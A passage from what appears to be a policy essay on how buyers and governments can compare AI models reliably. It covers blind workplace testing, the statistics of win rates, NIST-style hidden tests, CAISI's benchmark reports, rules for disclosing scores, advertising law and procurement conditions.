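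Scores also leave out speed. Dartmouth's rule of thumb is that larger models are slower, but GPT-OSS uses only about 5 billion of its 120 billion internal numbers for each piece of text, so it may well be the faster of the two. Dartmouth's final and most useful advice is to use benchmarks to narrow the choice to a few strong models, and then try those on one's own work.

### Running a test at work

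Suppose a town council wants to choose between two models for answering residents' letters, summarising reports and checking spreadsheets. Staff should draw the test tasks at random from the past few months' work, in proportion to how often each kind comes up. If they pick tasks they remember, they will probably get too many unusual ones. They should remove personal details and keep the answers colleagues wrote at the time.

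As in the designer's test of image generators, the council should run both models at the settings it would pay for, with as many attempts as staff normally allow. It should also give them the same files and tools and set a spending limit in advance.

Someone who won't grade the answers then removes the models' names, shuffles the order and gives every answer the same layout, because layout can sway readers, as it does on Chatbot Arena. Dartmouth Chat lets users send one prompt to two models, which is convenient for a quick comparison but doesn't replace hiding the names.

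The graders should write down their criteria before they see any answers. For a letter, the criteria might be that it answers the question, states the rules correctly, promises nothing the council can't do and needs no more than light editing. A letter that misstates the rules should fail, whatever its other merits. If the graders also mark some of their colleagues' old answers without knowing which they are, the council learns how often its own staff would meet the standard.

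Having an AI model do the grading would save many hours, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. People should therefore grade at least a sample, and neither competing model should be the only judge.

After marking each answer, the graders compare the two models' answers to each task and choose the one they would rather send. The comparisons show which model is better, but the marks are still needed to show whether either is good enough, since both could do worse than an ordinary member of staff.

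The council should also record what each answer costs and how long staff take to correct it. Suppose model A costs 40 cents a letter and staff spend four minutes correcting each draft, while model B costs 5 cents and staff spend six minutes. If staff time costs $30 an hour, a finished letter costs $2.40 with A and $3.05 with B. If both took four minutes to correct, B would be cheaper by 35 cents a letter.

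### How many comparisons are enough

If model A wins 30 of 50 comparisons, its win rate is 60%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 13.6 points, so its true win rate could be from about 46% to 74%. Because that range includes 50%, the council can't yet be confident that A is better.

The number of comparisons needed depends on how large the real difference is. These figures give about a four-in-five chance of detecting it, using the usual 5% standard for statistical significance:

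| True win rate of the better model | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 50 |
| 80% | 20 |

If model A really wins 60% of the time, a test with 50 comparisons would detect this only about one time in four. At three minutes each, 200 comparisons take ten hours, which is reasonable for a council that sends thousands of letters but too much for someone who writes two a week. That person can try 20 tasks and choose the cheaper model unless the other is clearly better.

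Each comparison has to use a different task. Running 20 letters ten times each gives 200 results, but they mostly show how the models handle those 20 letters. The council can leave out ties, but it then needs more tasks to reach the same number of decisive comparisons.

Before it starts testing, it should also decide when to stop. Suppose the two models are equally good, and staff check the results after every 40 comparisons and stop as soon as either model's lead looks statistically significant. Over 200 comparisons, they have about a 14% chance of declaring a winner, instead of the intended 5%.

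Developers change their products often, so the result won't stay valid for long. The council can save its tasks, settings and criteria and repeat a smaller version of the test after each major update, adding some recent letters each time. A test with 50 tasks will usually catch a large decline. Reusing old tasks makes the results comparable, and the recent letters are there in case the old ones have entered a model's training data.

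## Policy options for reliable comparison: public testing, reporting rules and advertising law

A council or a designer can compare two models on their own work, but few buyers can afford to do this for every new release. A public body could run one good test for everybody. NIST, the US standards agency, has done this with face recognition software for many years. Developers submit their programs, and NIST runs them on photographs the developers have never seen and publishes each developer's error rates.

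### How NIST tests face recognition

Entry is voluntary. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, the page for one of the tests, invites developers from anywhere in the world to take part for free. A developer signs an agreement and sends NIST an encrypted program. NIST checks that the program gives the same output on its own computers as on the developer's, then runs the full test.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, explain how NIST protects the test. NIST gives out no training images, and the software may not adapt to the images it sees or contact any server. If NIST catches a program trying to contact one, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. Each developer may submit only once every four months, partly to limit how fast it can tune its software to the test data. NIST still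 has this limit for its main tests. At that rate, Meta would have needed almost nine years to try the 27 private variants it tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4.

Developers also can't hide a bad result, because NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) rules out anonymous entries and commits the agency to publishing all results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST receives the software.

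The March 2026 results included more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. One company that entered for the first time, Iris ID, ranked 112th on border photographs with a false non-match rate of 0.0108, meaning its software failed to match about 1.1% of pairs of photographs showing the same person. At an airport with 100,000 passengers a day, about 1,080 would need another check.

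NIST measured that rate with the software set to mistakenly match only one in a million pairs of strangers. Without a common setting, a company could reject fewer genuine travellers just by letting in more impostors. A single average can also hide differences between groups. In 2019, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images and found that most were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others.

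Developers enter NIST's evaluations because buyers look at the results. US Customs and Border Protection relies partly on NIST to evaluate the algorithms it uses, FedScoop reported. According to Biometric Update, a NIST evaluation is expected or explicitly required for many public and private contracts.

### What carries over to generative AI

Keeping test questions hidden, publishing named results and limiting attempts would help in comparing generative AI models. These rules would work best for tasks with checkable answers, such as repairing a program or finding a figure in a long report. Unlike deciding whether two photographs show the same person, writing a letter of condolence has no single right answer, so a public test of writing would need human graders and would cost more.

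The four-month limit is too long for developers that replace their best models in less than three months. A tester could instead allow one scored attempt for each model that goes on sale, and publish every result.

A harder problem is that the best language models run on their developers' servers, whereas NIST runs face recognition software on its own computers. Testers have to send their questions to the developer's servers, so the developer could have a copy after the first test. The EU's code of practice already forbids developers to store safety evaluators' questions without permission, but outsiders can't easily check whether they comply.

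The safest solution is to use each question only once. Suppose a tester uses 500 new questions every three months, and each costs $500 to write and check. The questions would cost $1 million a year, which is affordable for a government, though very hard problems would cost much more. To tell whether a new set is harder than the last, the tester can run a few older open-weight models on both. Those models don't change, so a drop in their scores means the questions got harder.

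NIST has begun a hidden-data test of this kind for AI models, called the AI Technology Evaluation, and published the plan for it on 24 July (NIST 2026). Outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers supply models, and NIST puts the scores on a public leaderboard with the models' names and margins of error. NIST started with three tests and results from one model, and hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually.

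The first tests involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genetic data and events in videos, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*. NIST warns that scores on so few tasks may not predict performance on new ones. The programme therefore can't yet help someone choose a chatbot. It is also voluntary, so the leading developers may never enter.

### CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models

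The closest thing to a public test of leading chatbots is CAISI's series of reports on Chinese models, which began in September 2025 with several DeepSeek models. NIST announced in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the DeepSeek models lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption.

CAISI (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. It used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and chose them before seeing the results. These are some of the scores:

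| Benchmark | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
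| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | A few outsiders may have seen them | 79% | 63% | 46% |

CAISI combined the results using a method much like the one behind Epoch's index. DeepSeek scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each plus or minus 28. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own figures had put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Contamination may be one reason. In the table, DeepSeek was level with Opus or ahead of it in science and mathematics, but 16 or 17 points behind on the two tests with restricted questions. However, it was also 14 points behind on the public hacking test, so it may instead be worse at long tasks that involve using tools.

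On 8 July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

The report also shows that a hidden test can reverse the ranking of two American models. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 87.1% to 81.0% on the public SWE-bench Verified, but lost by 60.7% to 78.0% on the hidden PortBench. Both gaps are larger than chance would usually produce. The tests measure different kinds of programming, so the reversal doesn't prove that Opus had memorised anything, but a buyer who saw only the public scores would have wrongly expected Opus to be better at the kind of work PortBench tests.

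Later that month, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 for hacking ability only. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. CAISI has since assessed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August.

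### A tester with a side

CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI companies to win. When the first DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) said CAISI's priorities include shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. CAISI has also given models a "CCP alignment score", which measures how far their answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. A buyer in Brazil might also want to know how far those answers follow the US government's line.

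There is fair evidence that CAISI did not skew the scores themselves. It used the developers' recommended settings and checked its set-up by reproducing some of their published results. It gave GLM-5.2 a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. It also published a finding in China's favour, that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks.

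AISI, the British government's institute, also tested GLM-5.2 and got results similar to CAISI's. It found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months at hacking. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6, as CAISI had also found. AISI's results are a useful check but not a neutral one, because Britain is an American ally and works closely with CAISI.

Bias could more easily come from the design of the evaluation. CAISI gives each field equal weight, so hacking, where Chinese models are weak, counts as much as mathematics, where they are strong. It also tested the American models' abilities with some safeguards switched off, so the versions sold to customers may perform worse.

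CAISI could answer much of the objection by publishing its hidden questions once it retires them, so that Chinese researchers could check the scoring. It should also be required to publish every result, as NIST does with face recognition, which would prevent officials from halting its reports as they did in June.

### No general duty to publish comparable scores

No law in force in China, the EU, Britain or the United States appears to require AI developers to publish performance results that users can compare. China's regulator publishes a list of approved services, but the list has no scores. California and New York require large developers to publish information about catastrophic risks, but not information that would help a customer learn which model writes better code.

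The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring public scores. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must give their evaluation results to the Commission's AI Office. All developers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open models, must tell companies that build on their models what those models can and can't do. Neither duty requires developers to publish a table of scores.

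The Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. As Branford and Kraft note, these rules cover accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The maker must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. But Biometric Update reported a provisional EU agreement to postpone the high-risk rules, so they probably don't apply yet. When they do, each maker can still choose its own measure of accuracy, so a buyer may be unable to compare two products.

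### The minimum facts for a published score

The cheapest reform is a rule on what a developer must say when it publishes a score. NIST already offers some guidance in NIST AI 800-3, which argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model when they analyse results. That choice affects what a score means. A score of 80% can be the exact result on the benchmark's own tasks, or an estimate, with a margin of error, of performance on all similar tasks. An evaluator should say which it is.

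The guidance is voluntary, and developers often leave out the facts that a reader needs. A published score should come with at least these:

| Fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model, and whether customers can get it | Meta's high-ranked Llama 4 was not the one it released |
| Version of the benchmark, and what it is meant to measure | Researchers repaired or removed two-thirds of SWE-bench Pro's tasks |
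| Number of tasks and a 95% interval | Many leads of two points are noise |
| Attempts per task, and how the tester chose the answer | GPT-4 solved 17.9% of tasks in one run, but 32.7% in at least one of six |
| Every full run and every variant tried | The best of many tries looks too good |
| Harness, prompt, tools and reasoning effort | The harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points |
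| Spending limit and average cost per task | A slightly weaker model may be far cheaper |
| Whether the questions were public before training ended | The model may remember the answers |
| Who or what graded the answers, and how often the grader is wrong | AI judges and automatic tests make mistakes |
| Who ran the test, who paid, and who had seen the questions | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had most of the solutions |

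An entry could be short: "Model A, public version of 3 November, solved 412 of 500 unpublished repair tasks (82.4%, 95% interval 79.1–85.7). It had one attempt at each task, at high effort and in the standard harness, and the average cost was 40 cents. An earlier run scored 81.0%. A university ran the test with public money and graded it with ordinary unit tests." An appendix could give the full record of settings.

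The requirement in the second row of the table is harder to meet than it looks. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which either had a disputed definition of what they measured or did not define it. If a test's developers and a buyer understand "reasoning" differently, accurate figures for everything else won't help the buyer much.

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report contains many of these facts. It also states that CAISI ran a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seems to use the same one for its customers. A standard form would still help, because CAISI's reports don't use "±" consistently. Beside each benchmark score in the GLM-5.2 report, it means one standard error, while beside the overall scores in the DeepSeek V4 report, it means a 95% interval, about twice as wide. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench also went from 21.4% in the GLM-5.2 report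 to 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later, so it is safer to compare models within a single report.

Developers already have nearly all this information, so publishing it would take them little work. They could easily evade the rule by documenting their results perfectly but reporting only the benchmarks that went well. To prevent this, a regulator or an industry body could name a small core set of benchmarks that every developer has to report, and replace them as they saturate. Developers would then prepare for those benchmarks, so the core set should include some hidden questions.

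### Private attempts and sealed questions

A rule that developers must disclose every attempt depends on someone being able to count the attempts. A developer can run a public benchmark a hundred times in-house and disclose only three of the runs. When an outside tester holds the questions, as in NIST's face recognition tests, every attempt goes through the tester. A disclosure rule therefore works best for hidden tests and for arenas, where the operator already has the records. Publishing those records would take an arena's staff very little time, though the arena might lose customers who want to keep poor results private.

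The developer might still train the model on imitation questions. This is harder to stop but less of a problem, because the model can learn the skill being tested from similar questions. Test scores become misleading when the imitation questions copy quirks of the test that don't matter in real work.

When test questions are hidden, the public can't tell whether the tester changed the questions or scoring to favour someone. A partial solution from cryptography is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone with the file can recalculate the code, but nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the file. A tester could publish the hash of the questions and scoring rules before the test, and the files themselves after retiring them. If someone had changed even a word, the recalculated hash wouldn't match the published one. This costs almost nothing, but it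 doesn't stop the tester from secretly showing the questions to a favoured company or show whether the questions were any good.

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) describes a way to stop an AI judge from changing its score after learning which model wrote an answer. The judge scores the answer without being told the model's name. It then combines the score with a secret random number and puts a hash, a code computed from the two, on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. After that, the model reveals its name, and the judge publishes the score and the random number so that software can check them against the hash. The judge might still recognise the model by its style or learn its name another way, and the system doesn't hide the questions.

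The paper's evidence that AI judges favour certain names is weak. The test used 58 questions, and two of the 18 pairings of judge and model showed a statistically significant effect on the subjective questions, when about one would be expected to by chance. The paper's formula for the effect also has the opposite sign from the text's description, so the direction of the effect is uncertain too. Hiding the models' names is still sensible, because it is easy to do.

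Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, propose dividing the checking of AI systems among many auditors, who put up money and lose some of it if they cheat. *TRUST* lists tamper-proof leaderboards as one use. Using many auditors has a serious drawback for a hidden test, because each additional auditor who sees the questions could leak them.

A more useful technique for closed models would let a developer prove that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights. This could catch a company that submits one model for testing and sells another. Such proofs need much more computation, so they are probably not practical yet for tests of the largest models. CAISI has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data without its owner having to hand it over. For now, a contract that lets the tester inspect the developer's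 records is cheaper than most cryptographic methods and probably more effective.

### Paying testers and guaranteeing them access

Like safety evaluators, testers that depend on one developer's money or goodwill have a reason to be lenient. Governments could fund independent tests through taxes or a levy on developers.

Running the models would be a small part of the programme's cost. Testing 24 models a year on 2,000 tasks each, at $1 a task, would cost $48,000. Most of the money would go to people who write questions, grade answers and look for faults in the tests. A $10 million programme would cost 0.02% of the revenue of a single developer earning $50 billion. The levy should depend on revenue so that a start-up pays little, and developers shouldn't choose which tester gets the money.

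Funding a tester doesn't help if the developer can close the tester's account. Database companies have long used contract terms called DeWitt clauses to forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. A law could ban such terms for AI products and give accredited testers the right to buy access at the normal price, with usage limits high enough for a proper sample. Access a few weeks before launch would be even better, because otherwise the developer's own table of results is the only evidence available when most people first choose a model.

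A developer could recognise the testers' accounts and give them a faster or better version of the model. Restaurant critics avoid the same problem by booking under other names, and testers could repeat some of their tests through ordinary accounts. If the official account scored much higher, they would publish both figures.

Britain and the United States each have a publicly funded institute that can test unreleased models, but both mostly test for dangers. They could add a few ordinary office tasks to their tests at little cost. A separate office might be better suited to this work, since people who can test for biological weapons risks are scarce and grading a letter requires no security clearance.

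### False claims about performance

Existing advertising law covers AI products. In the United States, a company must have reasonable evidence for a factual claim before making it, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act if the company lacks that evidence.

The clearest example is Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, little better than guessing if half the texts were written by people. According to the FTC, the model behind the tool had been trained to classify academic writing, but Workado promoted the tool for much wider use. An order that became final in August 2025 requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for claims about how well such products work, keep that evidence, and tell customers about the settlement.

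The case against Workado was easy because the company gave a precise number and an independent test contradicted it. A developer of frontier models is more likely to publish a true score that gives a false impression. If it reports a score of 90% from the best of ten attempts, but most customers get only one attempt, the FTC could argue that the overall impression is misleading. It would have to show what customers understood, and a footnote about the test conditions would help the developer's defence. A claim such as "Our most capable model yet" would be even harder to challenge.

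Enforcement is also slow and fairly mild. Four months passed between the FTC's announcement of the Workado settlement and the final order, not counting the investigation. By then a frontier developer would probably have replaced the model. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first false claim of this kind, though breaking an order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. One or two well-chosen cases could still lead other companies' lawyers to read the results tables published at launch more carefully, at little public expense.

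EU law on comparative advertising may be more useful for those tables. It requires an advertiser that compares its product with a competitor's to compare relevant, representative and verifiable features. In a case about supermarket prices, the EU's Court of Justice held that people must be able to find out how to check such a comparison. A table that names rivals looks a lot like comparative advertising, and scores from an undisclosed harness on undisclosed tasks are hard to verify. A court might disagree, for instance if it treated a technical report as research rather than advertising. But a consumer group or competitor could test this in court under existing law.

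Requiring developers to report the minimum facts would make either kind of case easier. If a developer had to state the number of attempts, a false answer would be a plain lie, and the FTC wouldn't need to argue that the claim gave a misleading impression.

### What public buyers can require

Governments buy a lot of software and can set conditions on what they buy without regulating anyone who doesn't want to sell to them. The US government already does this with fingerprint software for its staff identity cards. The software has to comply with a technical standard, and NIST tests whether it does and publishes the results by company.

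CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI models at the purchasing stage for USAi, a platform through which agencies use AI tools. If that work includes performance tests and the government publishes the scores, private buyers could use them too. A contract could easily require publication.

Agencies need different things, so a single federal ranking would be a mistake. NIST has drafted a four-stage method, the TEVV-Athlon, for designing one's own assessment, and took comments on it until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A tax office could combine a shared hidden test of general abilities with a few hundred tasks from its own files. This would take staff perhaps several weeks, which is reasonable for a contract worth millions but not for twenty subscriptions.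 Smaller public bodies could share the work and the results, since town councils write similar letters.

A seller may prepare a special version for the test. Even NIST's face recognition agreement allows a company to submit a program that it doesn't sell, so a good rank doesn't guarantee that the product used at an airport is equally good. A government contract should require the seller to deliver the version that was tested, and should let the agency test again after every major update. If the new version does worse on the agreed tasks, the seller should have to keep the old one available for a few months so that the agency has time to switch.
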